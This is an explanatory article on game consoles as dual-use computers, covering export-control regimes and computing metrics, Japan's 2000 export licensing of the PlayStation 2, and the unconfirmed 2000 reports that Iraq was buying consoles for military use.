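# Game consoles as dual-use supercomputers: from PlayStation 2 export rules to PlayStation 3 clusters

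## How computing power became a controlled export

A game console is a computer designed and priced for playing video games at home. Its processor must do a great deal of fast arithmetic to draw moving three-dimensional scenes dozens of times a second, and scientists and weapon designers use the same kind of arithmetic. Since 2000, governments have had to decide several times whether gaming hardware sold to consumers also counts as strategic computing equipment, with Sony's PlayStation 2 and PlayStation 3 in the 2000s and with graphics cards for PC gaming today.

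The Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006) uses the term "dual-use" for goods and technologies created mainly for civilian purposes that can also be used to develop or improve military equipment. Sellers can export most civilian products freely, but for some dual-use goods they need an export licence, which is a government's permission to send the item abroad. Western governments already required such licences for fast computers during the Cold War.

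### What armies do with fast computers

Weapon designers use computers to simulate what they cannot easily test. In a nuclear weapon, explosives squeeze a metal core within millionths of a second, and a simulation tracks the shock, heat and neutrons in many small steps of space and time. Missile engineers calculate airflow and heating at several times the speed of sound. Radar engineers calculate how an aircraft's shape scatters radio waves. Radar sets also need fast processors to pick a target out of the noise. Codebreakers use computers to try enormous numbers of possible keys.

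The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined the government's case for controlling computer exports. GAO's *National Security Issues and Foreign Availability for High Performance Computer Exports* (1998) lists the uses that worried the government: nuclear weapons, cryptology, conventional weapons and military operations such as missile defence. Nuclear weapons were the only area in which officials had worked out how particular countries might use the machines, and at what speeds.

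In that nuclear analysis, finished in June 1998, the US Department of Energy concluded that computers mattered less than one might expect. The benefit of a faster machine depended on how complex the weapon was and, even more, on whether its designers had good data from nuclear tests. China stood to gain most, particularly if a treaty banned testing. India and Pakistan could make better use of fast computers than before because both had collected test data that May. A country building its first, simple bomb could manage with personal computers.

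The US Commerce and Defense Departments disagreed about how much computing power mattered to the military. Commerce, which issues the licences, told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that many military tasks ran well enough on machines whose export could not be controlled. Defense called high performance computing an enabling technology for modern warfare. Neither department offered much evidence. When GAO asked Commerce for its research, it cited a single study from 1995, and Defense could not produce an assessment of the military advantage particular countries would gain from the machines.

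### From COCOM to Wassenaar

One country's export licensing rule achieves little if a neighbour sells the same machine, so in 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to limit military-related sales to Communist countries. Japan joined in 1952 (Aoi, 2015, *Overview of Japan's Export Controls*). By the end, COCOM had 17 members, who met in Paris to agree technical specifications for three lists covering industrial goods, atomic energy and munitions. COCOM had no treaty basis, and each member enforced the lists through its own laws. According to the Congressional Research Service, decisions required consensus, so in practice any member could veto another's export of a listed good, and the United States was the most likely to do so.

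COCOM closed on 31 March 1994, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Its members kept using the old control lists while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. The arrangement's 33 founding members, including Russia, began applying its lists of weapons and dual-use goods on 1 November 1996.

Wassenaar is much looser. Its members agree on what belongs on the lists, but each decides alone whether to grant a licence, a principle diplomats call national discretion. The arrangement names no target countries. A member may approve a sale that another has refused, but if the goods are sensitive and essentially the same as those refused, it must report the approval within 60 days.

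Changing the lists still requires consensus, which has become hard to reach. Russia has consistently vetoed additions since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to Mondaq's *EU Updates Dual Use Export Control List*, and members' national controls have diverged as a result. The lists have continued to change, however. In September 2026 the European Commission added some advanced computing chips to the EU's version, based on decisions that Wassenaar and two other groupings took in 2025 and on further commitments by EU governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

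### Listed goods and suspect buyers

Governments can control computer exports in two ways. A list control sets a technical threshold, and any machine above it needs a licence for the destinations the rule covers, whoever the customer is. An end-use control depends on the buyer or the purpose, so a machine that appears on no list still needs a licence if, for example, it is going to a missile laboratory or the exporter knows that the customer intends to use it to build weapons. Aoi calls the broad form of this a catch-all control, and Japan adopted one for weapons of mass destruction in 2002.

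American export rules of the 1990s took into account a computer's speed, its destination and its buyer. They sorted countries into four tiers by risk and set speed limits in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. From January 1996 a civilian buyer in Russia or China could receive a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while a military buyer in the same country needed a licence for anything above 2,000 MTOPS. The rules essentially prohibited exports of high performance computers to the countries of greatest concern, including Iran, Iraq and Libya. The Commerce Department also published an Entity List of foreign organisations that it judged likely to divert goods to weapons of mass destruction or missiles, to show exporters which customers required a licence.

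Exporters can apply a list control using the product's specification, which the manufacturer has, but to apply an end-use control they need to know who the customer is and what the customer plans, which they may be unable to find out.

### What a speed figure measures

Computer speed is usually measured in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. Each operation is one calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A gigaFLOPS is a billion operations per second and a teraFLOPS is a trillion. An exaFLOPS, the scale of today's largest machines, is a million teraFLOPS.

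Peak performance is the speed a chip would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy at every tick of its clock. Engineers calculate it by multiplication, without running a program. Sustained performance is the speed on a real program, where the arithmetic units often sit idle waiting for data. The gap between the two can be wide. The Chinese supercomputer LineShine, which still headed the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking in November 2026 (TOP500, 2026), has 13.79 million processor cores running at 1.55 billion ticks a second. At 128 operations per core per tick, its peak is 2.736 exaFLOPS. It sustained 2.198 exaFLOPS, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, the test of dense algebra that decides the ranking, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). It also ranked first in the world on HPCG, a test that imitates programs that spend much of their time fetching scattered data, but its speed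 there was 0.022 exaFLOPS, less than 1% of peak.

Precision matters as much as speed. Single-precision numbers occupy 32 bits and carry about seven significant decimal digits, while double-precision numbers occupy 64 bits and carry about sixteen. Games need only single precision because an error in the eighth digit of a pixel's position is invisible. Many scientific programs need double precision because small errors accumulate when a long simulation repeats its sums millions of times. Chips usually process shorter numbers faster, sometimes much faster. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, runs 9.2 times faster on a test that allows mixed precision than on the double-precision Linpack, so a FLOPS figure that omits the precision can mislead by about that factor.

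Regulators have had to turn all this into a single number that an exporter can look up:

- MTOPS served as the US unit for computer export limits from 1991 to 2006.
- APP, adjusted peak performance, replaced it and counts weighted teraFLOPS.
- TPP, total processing performance, has been the score in US rules for advanced chips since 2023.

Each of these measures describes theoretical capacity. GAO noted in 1998 that a higher MTOPS score indicated greater raw performance in principle but did not show how a given machine would perform on a given task.

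### Why a hundred machines do less than a hundred machines' work

A cluster is a set of separate computers, called nodes, connected by a network so that they can work on one problem. Clusters matter to export control because a buyer can assemble one from machines that each fall below the export limit.

Suppose a simulation takes one computer 100 hours, and two of those hours go to steps that can't be divided among machines, such as reading the input and putting the answer together. If 100 nodes split the other 98 hours evenly, each works for 0.98 hours. The job then takes 2.98 hours, so the cluster is about 34 times as fast as one computer. But the nodes must also exchange results as they work. If each spends a total of one hour waiting for the others, the job takes 3.98 hours and the speedup drops to about 25 times. Adding another 900 nodes would cut the divisible work to about six minutes,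 but the other three hours would remain, so the cluster would be only about 32 times as fast as one computer.

In general, if *s* is the share of the work that cannot be divided, *c* the waiting time as a share of the original running time, and *n* the number of nodes, then

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n* + *c*).

Without the waiting term, the formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967. Because *c* tends to grow as nodes are added, the formula overestimates the performance of large clusters.

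The time nodes lose depends heavily on the interconnect, the links that carry data between them. Engineers judge an interconnect by its bandwidth, the amount of data it moves per second, and its latency, the delay before a message arrives. Memory per node also matters. An airflow model with a billion grid points and five double-precision values at each point fills 40 gigabytes, so it must be split across at least 40 nodes if each has one gigabyte. Each node handles one block of the grid and must receive new values from the edges of neighbouring blocks at every time step. About 6% of the points in a cube 100 points wide lie on its faces, compared with about 12% in a cube half as wide. Nodes with less memory hold smaller blocks, so they must exchange more data for each calculation.

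Some jobs require almost no communication between nodes. In a brute-force search for a cipher key, each node tests its own range of keys and sends nothing until one of them works, so a hundred machines do almost a hundred times the work of one. A cluster poorly suited to bomb design might therefore be very good for codebreaking.

By 2000 such clusters had already exceeded American export limits. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) cites clusters built from readily available parts and rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the United States required a licence for exports to Russia and China only above 28,000. Analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, found that these clusters performed up to about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel computers, and that linking the machines added 10 to 30% to their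 cost. They wrote that controlling single computers while ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

The 70,000 figure needs some care, because GAO itself warned that multiplying one machine's MTOPS by the number of processors is inaccurate. The calculation ignores the time spent distributing tasks and exchanging results. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, added that a cluster is harder to operate than to build, since without a vendor's software the staff must schedule jobs and move data by hand. Some specialists also believed that certain military problems, including battlefield tasks that need an immediate answer, would not run on clusters at all. A limit on single machines could still be useful for those problems.

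### Why goods from a shop strain the controls

*High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) lists the conditions for computer export controls to work. There must be important security problems that only fast computers can solve, countries of concern must be able to pursue those problems, and the computers must have features that make control possible. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". Consumer electronics mainly threatened the last condition.

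Traditional supercomputers are easy to track because few are sold and customers usually need the manufacturer's engineers to keep them running. Industry experts told GAO that perhaps 300 of these specialised machines were sold worldwide each year. Manufacturers of ordinary processors expected to make tens of thousands of a single model each month, and a popular console sells in the millions. Because a single company makes the console, a government can set conditions on shipments from the factory, but officials cannot track the consoles once they have reached retailers around the world.

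Speed limits also become outdated quickly. A fixed limit soon covers office equipment, while a limit raised to match the market permits exports that were forbidden a year earlier. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already described fixed thresholds for supercomputers as obsolete. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) estimated that controls would not be workable below about 7,000 MTOPS. According to GAO, it argued that controlling slower machines would cost too much and harm the credibility of the whole system. By the autumn of 2000, the industry expected a single mass-market processor to reach 6,100 MTOPS and a computer with four of them to reach about 24,000. The US government had by then revised its limits five times since 1993.

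End-use controls were meant to catch the cases that control lists miss, but they rely on a seller who can identify the customer, and a shop assistant has no reason to ask who the buyer is. Someone who wants a hundred consoles can visit several shops, or buy from a wholesaler who never learns where they are going.

Some experts GAO consulted discussed controlling network equipment instead, since separate computers must be connected to work as a supercomputer. Government and industry specialists thought this would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. The switches and interface cards were cheap, made in many countries, and already sold worldwide. Only some high-end proprietary equipment seemed controllable.

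## Japan's export licence for the PlayStation 2 in 2000

In March 2000 Japan's trade ministry required a licence to export Sony's new PlayStation 2 in quantity. *Have you played the war on terror* (Stahl, 2016) describes this as the first use of Japan's foreign trade law on a game console. The ministry simplified the procedure within weeks, and Sony launched the console in North America and Europe that autumn. The episode nevertheless gave the PlayStation 2 a lasting reputation as a machine that could guide missiles.

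### From the launch to the minister's statement

Sony put the PlayStation 2 on sale in Japan on 4 March 2000 for 39,800 yen. Customers bought 980,000 in the first three days, according to The Independent. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) imposed an export control on the console the same month. *Sony*, a Reuters report by Chang (2000), cites a ministry official who confirmed this. A spokeswoman for Sony Computer Entertainment, the subsidiary that made the console, told Reuters that the company had known of the restrictions since the launch.

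Most people learned of the control six weeks later, over the weekend of 15 and 16 April. The Mainichi newspaper reported that exporters would need special permits because the ministry considered the console adaptable to military use. The Asahi newspaper compared parts of the console to a small supercomputer. The Kyodo news agency, quoting industry sources, reported that the console and its memory card now counted as "general-purpose products related to conventional weapons". Foreign outlets reported the story on Monday 17 April, including the Los Angeles Times with *Sony's High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*.

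The trade minister, Takashi Fukaya, responded on Tuesday 18 April, according to DVD Review's *Do they know what they want*. Kyodo quoted him as saying that the console was "after all, a general-purpose product" and that the ministry had simplified the procedures. Widescreen Review's *Japan Eases Export Limits On Sony PlayStation2* (2000) includes the same statement, but neither article describes the simplified procedures.

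Hong (2000) reported in *Loosened Controls* that the ministry had reclassified the console as a general-purpose product. That is doubtful, because the category Kyodo had named two days earlier already contained the words "general-purpose", the usual term in Japanese export law for dual-use goods on the Wassenaar list, which includes machine tools and telephone exchanges. The change was in the paperwork, and Fukaya was probably describing the status the console already had.

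### How the law reached a console

METI's *Security Export Control Guidance [Introduction]* (2025), from the ministry that succeeded MITI in 2001, explains the three layers of Japan's export rules. The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act gives the government the power to require licences. A cabinet order, the Export Trade Control Order, lists the kinds of goods that need one, and a ministerial order sets the technical specifications that determine whether a particular product is covered.

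Article 48 of the act requires the minister's permission for exports that could hinder international peace and security, according to training material from CISTEC, a Japanese export control association. The cabinet order defines those exports by type of goods and destination, and goods on the main list need permission for every destination. Sony therefore needed permission to ship the PlayStation 2 to California, even though its American customers were not suspected of building missiles.

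The Cabinet of Japan's *Export Trade Control Order* (1949) sorts listed goods into numbered rows. In a version from about 2006, weapons are in row 1, nuclear goods in row 2, chemical and biological goods in row 3, and rockets and drones, with their guidance sets, in row 4. Most other dual-use goods are in rows 5 and up, including computers in row 8 and communications equipment and encryption devices in row 9.

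Low-value consignments of goods in rows 5 to 13 and row 15 generally need no licence, but weapons and missile parts need one whatever their value. In 2000 newspapers reported that a small-value exemption applied to the PlayStation 2. If the order had the same structure then, MITI must have listed the console in one of the broader rows, most plausibly the one for computers or the one that includes encryption, and not as a weapon or missile equipment. Out-Law, a legal news service, was therefore mistaken when it reported that Japan had classified the console as a "military weapon". It also misdated the launch to April.

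A second exemption in the 2006 text fits a console well. The minister may exempt certain computers and encryption products from licensing if their specifications, and the way shops sell them, make it unnecessary to examine each transaction. Fukaya's remark about a general-purpose product follows similar reasoning, but no report from April 2000 connects his decision to this clause, which may not have existed in that form then.

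### The second console

Exports worth up to 50,000 yen ($472) reportedly needed no licence, according to DVD Review's *Does the Cold War loom again*. A PlayStation 2 cost 39,800 yen ($376), so a tourist could take one home freely but needed government permission to take two. Two Reuters reports, Chang and Widescreen Review's *Japan Slaps Export Controls On PlayStation2* (2000), wrongly put the threshold at "more than two consoles".

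Asahi reported a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of $18,900, about 2 million yen at that week's exchange rate. Japan has since raised its penalties. METI (2023) lists maximums of ten years in prison and 10 million yen for unlicensed exports connected with weapons of mass destruction, for offences before October 2017, when tougher penalties took effect.

The 50,000 yen limit was stricter than Japan's general limit, which the 2006 text sets at 1,000,000 yen. The general limit would have let the same tourist carry 25 consoles. The text reserves the lower limit for goods on a separate, shorter list and for certain destinations. The newspapers did not say which reason, if either, applied to the PlayStation 2.

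Customs officers had to confirm that an exporter held a licence or did not need one. The limit was based on the value of each shipment, so it did little to stop a buyer who split up a purchase. Ten travellers carrying one console each would all have stayed below it. The limit affected Sony much more, because its commercial shipments contained thousands of consoles and always exceeded it.

Warnings about the export law were not unusual on Japanese electronics. The NEC laptop manual *輸出に関する注意事項* ("Notes on export") tells owners that they may need the ministry's permission even to carry the computer abroad, and that taking it without required permission is punishable by law. Sony's spokesman, Kenichi Fukunaga, told the Los Angeles Times that the export control law had covered other Sony products before, but journalists treated the PlayStation 2 differently because it was a toy.

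### Inside the PlayStation 2

Sony Computer Entertainment and Toshiba designed the console's main processor, the Emotion Engine. Sony rated it at 6.2 gigaFLOPS and gave the console 32 megabytes of main memory, according to a retrospective by the consumer technology site Make Tech Easier.

The processor's most distinctive parts were two vector units, circuits that perform the same operation on several numbers at once. A game describes a car or a building as thousands of points in space. To turn the car or move the camera, the processor multiplies the coordinates of each point by a four-by-four grid of numbers, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions. A vector unit could do four multiplications and four additions per clock cycle, so it could process a point in about four cycles. One vector unit mostly helped the central core with tasks such as physics, and the other prepared shapes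 for a separate graphics chip, which drew them on the screen.

Sony's peak speed rating of 6.2 gigaFLOPS follows from the Emotion Engine's design. The chip ran at just under 300 MHz and had ten arithmetic units, nine in the vector units and one in the central core. Each could do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. Together they could do 20 operations per cycle, about 300 million times a second, which makes about 6 gigaFLOPS. Some slower division circuits supply the remaining 0.2.

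Memory speed made that peak hard to approach outside games. The main memory could deliver 3.2 gigabytes a second, or 800 million single-precision numbers. To keep up with 6.2 billion operations a second, a program had to use each number it fetched in about eight operations. Moving a point in a game comes close, with 28 operations on four numbers, or seven per number. Adding two long lists of numbers falls far short, because each addition requires reading two numbers and writing a third. The console could therefore do about 270 million such additions a second, or 4% of its rated peak.

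The Emotion Engine also handled only single-precision numbers in hardware. Programmers who needed double precision had to emulate it in software, which was much slower. The console's 32 megabytes of memory was also small for a simulation. The billion-point airflow model described earlier, with 40 gigabytes of data, would fill the memory of 1,250 consoles. Neither limit affects the speed rating, and Pang's *Playstation 2 Under Export Controls* repeats a 1999 New York Times report that the console counted as a supercomputer by American standards.

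The PlayStation 2's memory card plugged into the front of the console and stored saved games in 8 megabytes of memory. It used MagicGate, a Sony copy-protection system that encrypts the stored data and controls copying through chips in both the card and the reader, according to PS2 Developer wiki's *Magic Gate*. The card had no part in drawing graphics, but The Independent mistakenly credited the console's fast graphics to a sophisticated memory card and named the card as the reason for the export control.

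### Encryption or image processing?

The better-known of two explanations for why MITI acted is that the console processed images fast enough for missile guidance. Asahi drew that comparison, and people in the industry gave Kyodo a similar explanation, saying that the machine contained components suitable for military devices such as guidance systems.

The other explanation is encryption. Game Developer, a trade site, reported that the console and its memory cards came under the law because of the system's encryption technology. The business news service Nikkei Online called MagicGate encryption one possible reason, according to *psx 2 import stukje* on the Dutch site Gamer.nl. According to Hong, MITI first imposed controls in early March because of encryption, then added restrictions in April because it believed the components could be adapted to weapons. Make Tech Easier cites an Australian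 Broadcasting Corporation report of 18 April that also treated the processor and the card's encryption as separate concerns.

Officials and Sony said much less than the newspapers did. The ministry official quoted by Reuters confirmed that the control existed and dated from March. Fukaya called the console a general-purpose product. Fukunaga confirmed the special regulations but declined to discuss military uses. According to Nikkei Online, Sony told customers on its Japanese website that the law prohibited taking the console or its memory card out of the country without the ministry's consent. That notice is the closest thing to an official text in any of these accounts, and it includes no reason for the restriction. It cites the law as of 18 June 1999, almost nine months before the console went on sale, so the date probably identifies the version of the rules that Sony had consulted.

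The memory card is the best evidence that encryption was the reason for the licence requirement. Sony's notice and Kyodo's report both name it alongside the console, but a card that stores saved games is no use for processing images. Encryption was already a familiar subject of export control. A report by IPA, Japan's information-technology promotion agency, notes that the Wassenaar countries had agreed to restrict encryption exports to countries of concern, and that the United States eased its own rules in January 2000. The Wassenaar list then exempted mass-market encryption products only if their keys were no longer than 64 bits, so the controls could easily cover an ordinary consumer device.

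MITI most likely listed the memory card for its encryption, which could also explain the control on the console, since the console contained the other half of the MagicGate system. But the console may have been listed for its processor's speed, or for both reasons, so MITI's reasoning there remains uncertain. Hong's timetable is harder to accept, because the ministry official dated the control to March and Sony said it had known since the launch. The press probably discovered the control in April and supplied the missile explanation then.

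The ministry had recent cause to worry about ordinary electronics. The Christian Science Monitor's *'Made in Japan'- security threat?* described the alarm in 1999, after North Korea's Taepodong missile launch, over Japanese components found in North Korean weapons. Ichita Yamamoto, a member of parliament campaigning for tougher export controls, said a missile partly made in Japan was threatening the country. A North Korean vessel that South Korea sank in December 1998 carried Japanese civilian radar and communications equipment. In January 2000, police arrested two Japanese men on suspicion of illegally shipping parts for anti-tank rocket launchers to Iran.

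### Could a console guide a missile?

The Los Angeles Times described missile guidance as a system in which a camera on the missile sends pictures to a distant operator, who sends back steering signals. Such a missile also needs a radio link and controls for its fins, but hardly any computing power, because the operator recognises the target.

The military analysts quoted by Widescreen Review were thinking of a harder case, the American Tomahawk cruise missile, which has to navigate by itself. It tracks its position with gyroscopes and accelerometers, whose small errors add up over a long flight. To correct them, it measures the height of the ground below with radar and searches a stored map for the same sequence of heights. Closer to the target, it photographs the ground and searches a stored picture for the best match. Later versions also use satellite navigation.

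Matching pictures takes the most computing. Suppose the missile compares a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels with a stored picture at 10,000 different positions. Each comparison takes 10,000 multiplications and 10,000 additions, so the search takes 200 million operations. A PlayStation 2 running at a tenth of its rated peak would finish in about a third of a second. At 880 kilometres an hour, the missile would travel about 80 metres in that time, a distance its other instruments could easily track.

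The analysts were right that the console was fast enough for this search, but so was an ordinary PC processor in 2000. The Tomahawk had been matching pictures since the 1980s on far slower computers. A government that wanted a cruise missile would have found the engine, the accurate gyroscopes and the detailed pictures of enemy territory much harder to obtain. Japan's export list covered missile guidance sets separately, in row 4.

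The console would also have been hard to use in a missile. Its graphics chip turns descriptions of objects into pictures, whereas a missile has to work out its position from a picture. The vector units could do this, but engineers would have to write new software, connect the console to the missile's sensors and controls, and protect the electronics from vibration and extreme temperatures. Defence and video game experts quoted that December in *Experts weigh in on Iraqi Playstations* (Huffman, 2000) also said the console would not be a major asset to Iraq's military.

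The small-value exemption further weakens the missile explanation, because a missile needs one guidance computer and anybody could take one PlayStation 2 out of Japan without a licence. The reports of April 2000 were about missiles, but the rule would have made more sense against a buyer who wanted to link hundreds of consoles.

Kensuke Ebata, a military commentator quoted by Asahi, said only that many civilian products contained technology with military uses and that the PlayStation 2 was naturally among them. Stahl later wrote that the government's grounds were that the console was powerful enough to serve as "an actual missile guidance system", but in the original reports, Kyodo's sources had spoken only of components that such a system could use.

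### Sony's response and the overseas launch

Sony officials told Reuters that the export control amounted to little more than extra paperwork, and one said that the company had planned its overseas business with export restrictions in mind. Sony would not make the console less powerful to escape the rules, because the console had to remain competitive for five years. Another official told Asahi that the company had "mixed feelings" about building a console good enough to attract legal restrictions. Fukunaga predicted that the government would eventually have to review the rules as competitors caught up.

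Accounts differ on whether Sony already had an export permit. Fukunaga told the Los Angeles Times that the company expected to receive one, while the spokeswoman quoted by Chang said that the ministry had already given permission for the United States and Europe. If the spokeswoman was right, Sony had permission before Fukaya announced any relaxation of the rules, and his simpler procedure only made later shipments more convenient.

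Sony's shares fell by about 9% that Monday, but the whole Tokyo market was plunging after record losses on Wall Street, so the fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed the export control. Kyodo's industry sources feared that the rules would hold Sony back in competing with Microsoft, which was preparing its first Xbox. Masahiro Ono, an analyst at Warburg Dillon Read, expected no such effect because demand for the console was strong.

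Ono was right about the launch. Sony had always planned to start selling the console overseas later in 2000, and it did so in North America on 26 October and in Europe on 24 November. Sony halved its first American shipment from one million consoles to 500,000, but it blamed a component shortage. According to Make Tech Easier, which does not name its original source, Sony had permission to export by May, but shipments to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea remained restricted.

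Japan never banned exports of the PlayStation 2, although many people came to believe that it had. The confusion can be traced to Sony's notice and to press reports. The notice used the word "prohibits", then added an exception for exporters with the ministry's consent. Gamer.nl told Dutch readers who hoped to import a console that it was simply forbidden. ArtsJournal's *War Games*, citing the Melbourne newspaper The Age, reported that Japan had decided to "restrict all exports", which is accurate if it refers to licensing but is easily read as a ban.

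The control could influence where Sony sent its consoles, but none of these accounts mentions MITI refusing a shipment. Once shops in America and Europe stocked the PlayStation 2, buyers no longer needed to take one out of Japan.

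## Reports that Iraq was buying PlayStations in bulk

Less than eight weeks after the PlayStation 2 went on sale in the United States, a news site reported that Iraq was buying thousands of the consoles there for military use. Iraq had been under United Nations sanctions since it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and the US government suspected it of rebuilding its weapons programmes. The story spread worldwide within days. Nobody has confirmed it, and the one group of buyers that investigators identified had bought an older, far less powerful console.

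### The WorldNetDaily story

On 19 December 2000, WorldNetDaily, a conservative American news site, published *Why Iraq's buying up Sony PlayStation 2's* (Farah, 2000), which cited a secret report by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). According to Farah, the DIA believed that people had bought as many as 4,000 PlayStation 2s in the United States and shipped them to Iraq in the previous two to three months. The Customs Service and the FBI were investigating.

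The rest of the story came from military and intelligence officials whom Farah did not name. One admitted to having been "highly skeptical" until computer experts at the Defense Department explained that linking the consoles was feasible. An intelligence source passed on another expert's estimate that 12 to 15 linked consoles could control a drone, which Iraq might use to deliver chemical weapons. The officials also suggested that Iraq could use the consoles to calculate the paths of long-range missiles or the energy a nuclear bomb would release.

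According to Farah, the consoles got across the border because Jordanian and Turkish inspectors rarely examined shipments under 100 pounds. A PlayStation 2 weighed just over four pounds, so such a shipment could hold at most 24 of them, even without packaging. Moving 4,000 consoles would have taken at least 167 shipments, which an organised smuggler could manage in two or three months.

The story sounded more authoritative as other outlets repeated it. Nissman (2000) wrote in *Iraq Report*, a bulletin from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, that the British news site Ananova attributed the story to American defence experts and described the leaked report as confirming the shipments. Ananova had apparently found no new evidence. Webmaster Jim (2001), in *Wired magazine citation*, told other NetBSD users that Wired magazine had taken up the story in its April 2001 issue,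 where Jeremy Hay discussed whether buyers could run Linux or NetBSD, two free operating systems, on the consoles.

Some journalists doubted the story from the start. The Register's *Iraq buys 4000 PlayStation 2s in world conquest bid* compared it to a scare of the early 1980s, when the Soviet military was supposedly collecting Sinclair ZX81 home computers because their processors could control nuclear missiles. Out-Law quoted a source close to British intelligence, anonymous like Farah's, who had told the news site ZDNet that the DIA's concern was "complete cobblers" and that Iraq had no shortage of PCs.

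### The Detroit purchases

NBC News soon broadcast a more detailed account, which Dunne (2000) summarised on 22 December in *NBC News Says Iraqis Buying Up Playstations*. Government sources told NBC that an informant had approached US Customs about a month earlier. The informant said that an organised group with ties to Iraq was buying thousands of PlayStations from toy shops in Detroit for the Iraqi military to use in weapons systems.

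Federal investigators followed up the tip and learned that the group had been unable to get any PlayStation 2s, which most Christmas shoppers could not find either. It had bought 1,400 original PlayStations instead, and the investigators could not confirm that any had gone to Iraq.

The original PlayStation, which Sony first sold in 1994, was much less powerful than the PlayStation 2. Its processor ran at 34 MHz, about a ninth of the PlayStation 2's clock speed, and could execute roughly 30 million instructions a second. It had 2 megabytes of main memory and no hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which is most of what a scientific program does. Even if someone had linked all 1,400 consoles with no loss of speed, together they could have executed only 42 billion instructions a second. Forty good PCs could do the same in 2000, and they also had floating-point units.

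Later accounts left out this detail. On 26 December, Krebs (2000) wrote in *Saddam Couldn't Get Playstations If He Tried* that NBC and others had cited a customs officer about PlayStation 2s leaving Detroit toy shops for Iraq. By mid-January, Orlando Weekly was saying that NBC had reported that Iraqi buyers might have bought thousands of PlayStation 2s, which is nearly the opposite of what the investigators had found.

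Farah's article had already mixed up the two consoles. A military intelligence officer told him that each PlayStation contained a 32-bit processor as powerful as those in most desktop computers. The original PlayStation had a 32-bit processor, but it was much slower than a desktop computer's. Farah also wrote that the machine had a 128-bit processor running at 300 MHz and could draw 75 million polygons (the small flat shapes that make up a three-dimensional picture) a second. Those figures describe the PlayStation 2. The officer may have misspoken, or the intelligence may have concerned the older console and somebody along the way assumed it meant the new one.

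The DIA's figure and the Detroit tip may have the same origin. Both involve thousands of consoles bought in the United States that autumn, and customs was investigating both. The DIA could have recorded an informant's claim before anyone checked it. No official has said this happened, but it would explain why the number fell from 4,000 to 1,400, and the model changed, once investigators looked into the claim.

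### Were toys exempt from the sanctions?

Farah thought Iraq had found a loophole in UN sanctions, which he wrote prohibited the sale of almost all computer hardware to Iraq but did not cover video game systems. Out-Law and Huffman both repeated the point. Such a loophole would have given Iraq a reason to want consoles even though ordinary computers would have served better.

The legal texts contain no such loophole. The UN's *Security Council resolution 661* (1990) required states to stop their nationals from supplying Iraq with "any commodities or products", except medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. In the US Code of Federal Regulations, *Prohibited exportation and reexportation of goods, technology, or services to Iraq* also banned exports of all goods to Iraq without authorisation, apart from certain donations such as food. Sending a toy to Iraq without permission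 was therefore illegal, regardless of the hardware it contained.

American computer export rules may also have applied to the console. According to Krebs, the limit was 6 MTOPS for Iraq and other countries that the United States listed as sponsors of terrorism, and 28,000 for nearly all others. Majak, the assistant secretary for export administration at the US Commerce Department, told Krebs that the PlayStation 2 almost certainly exceeded 6. Dunne's statement that no export controls applied to "sophisticated computer toys" is therefore wrong about shipments to Iraq, but fair about purchases in Detroit, where shops did not have to ask for a licence.

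Huffman noted that customs officers did not look closely at toys, whereas a crate of computers would attract attention. A smuggler might therefore prefer consoles, but the advantage was small because Iraq was already good at smuggling computers. StrategyPage's *Procurement* (2003) describes documents, captured after the American invasion, that show Saddam Hussein's government spending hundreds of millions of dollars on American equipment, including computers, in breach of the embargo. It paid up to three times the normal price and usually bought through middlemen, with a company in Jordan or Syria as the legal recipient.

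### How well the evidence holds up

The dates do not fit the PlayStation 2 well. The buying supposedly began two to three months before 19 December, between mid-September and mid-October, but Sony did not launch the console in North America until 26 October. That would have left less than eight weeks for the buyers to find 4,000 consoles and send them to the Middle East, and for the DIA to learn of it and write its report. The original PlayStation had been in American shops for five years.

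Sony's spokeswoman, Molly Smith, told Krebs that anyone claiming to have a large number of PlayStation 2s was "probably pulling your leg". The size of Sony's first American shipment weakens that objection, since 4,000 consoles would have been less than 1% of the 500,000 shipped. Buyers on eBay were bidding up to $1,000 for a console, according to NCSA's *Playing the Supercomputer Game*, and at that price 4,000 would have cost $4 million. Iraq could have afforded that, as its government held $550 million in Lebanese and Jordanian banks, according to StrategyPage. It would have been harder to collect the consoles a few at a time, in the busiest weeks of the year, without any retailer noticing.

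Those auction prices suggest an ordinary reason for a group to visit Detroit toy shops. Anyone who found PlayStation 2s that December could resell them at a large profit, and a shopper who found none might settle for the older model. "Ties to Iraq" could also describe many people in the Detroit area, which has one of the largest Iraqi communities in the United States.

After the 2003 invasion, American investigators had far better access to Iraq's purchasing records. Immigration and customs agents spent six months tracing what remained of the Iraqi military's equipment and found about 14 good leads on American companies, according to NBC News' *U.S. probing arms shipped to Iraq*. The leads came from weapons components that appeared to be American. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons programmes, traced military and dual-use goods bought between 1998 and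 2003 to new suppliers in Russia, North Korea, Poland, India, Belarus, Taiwan and Egypt.

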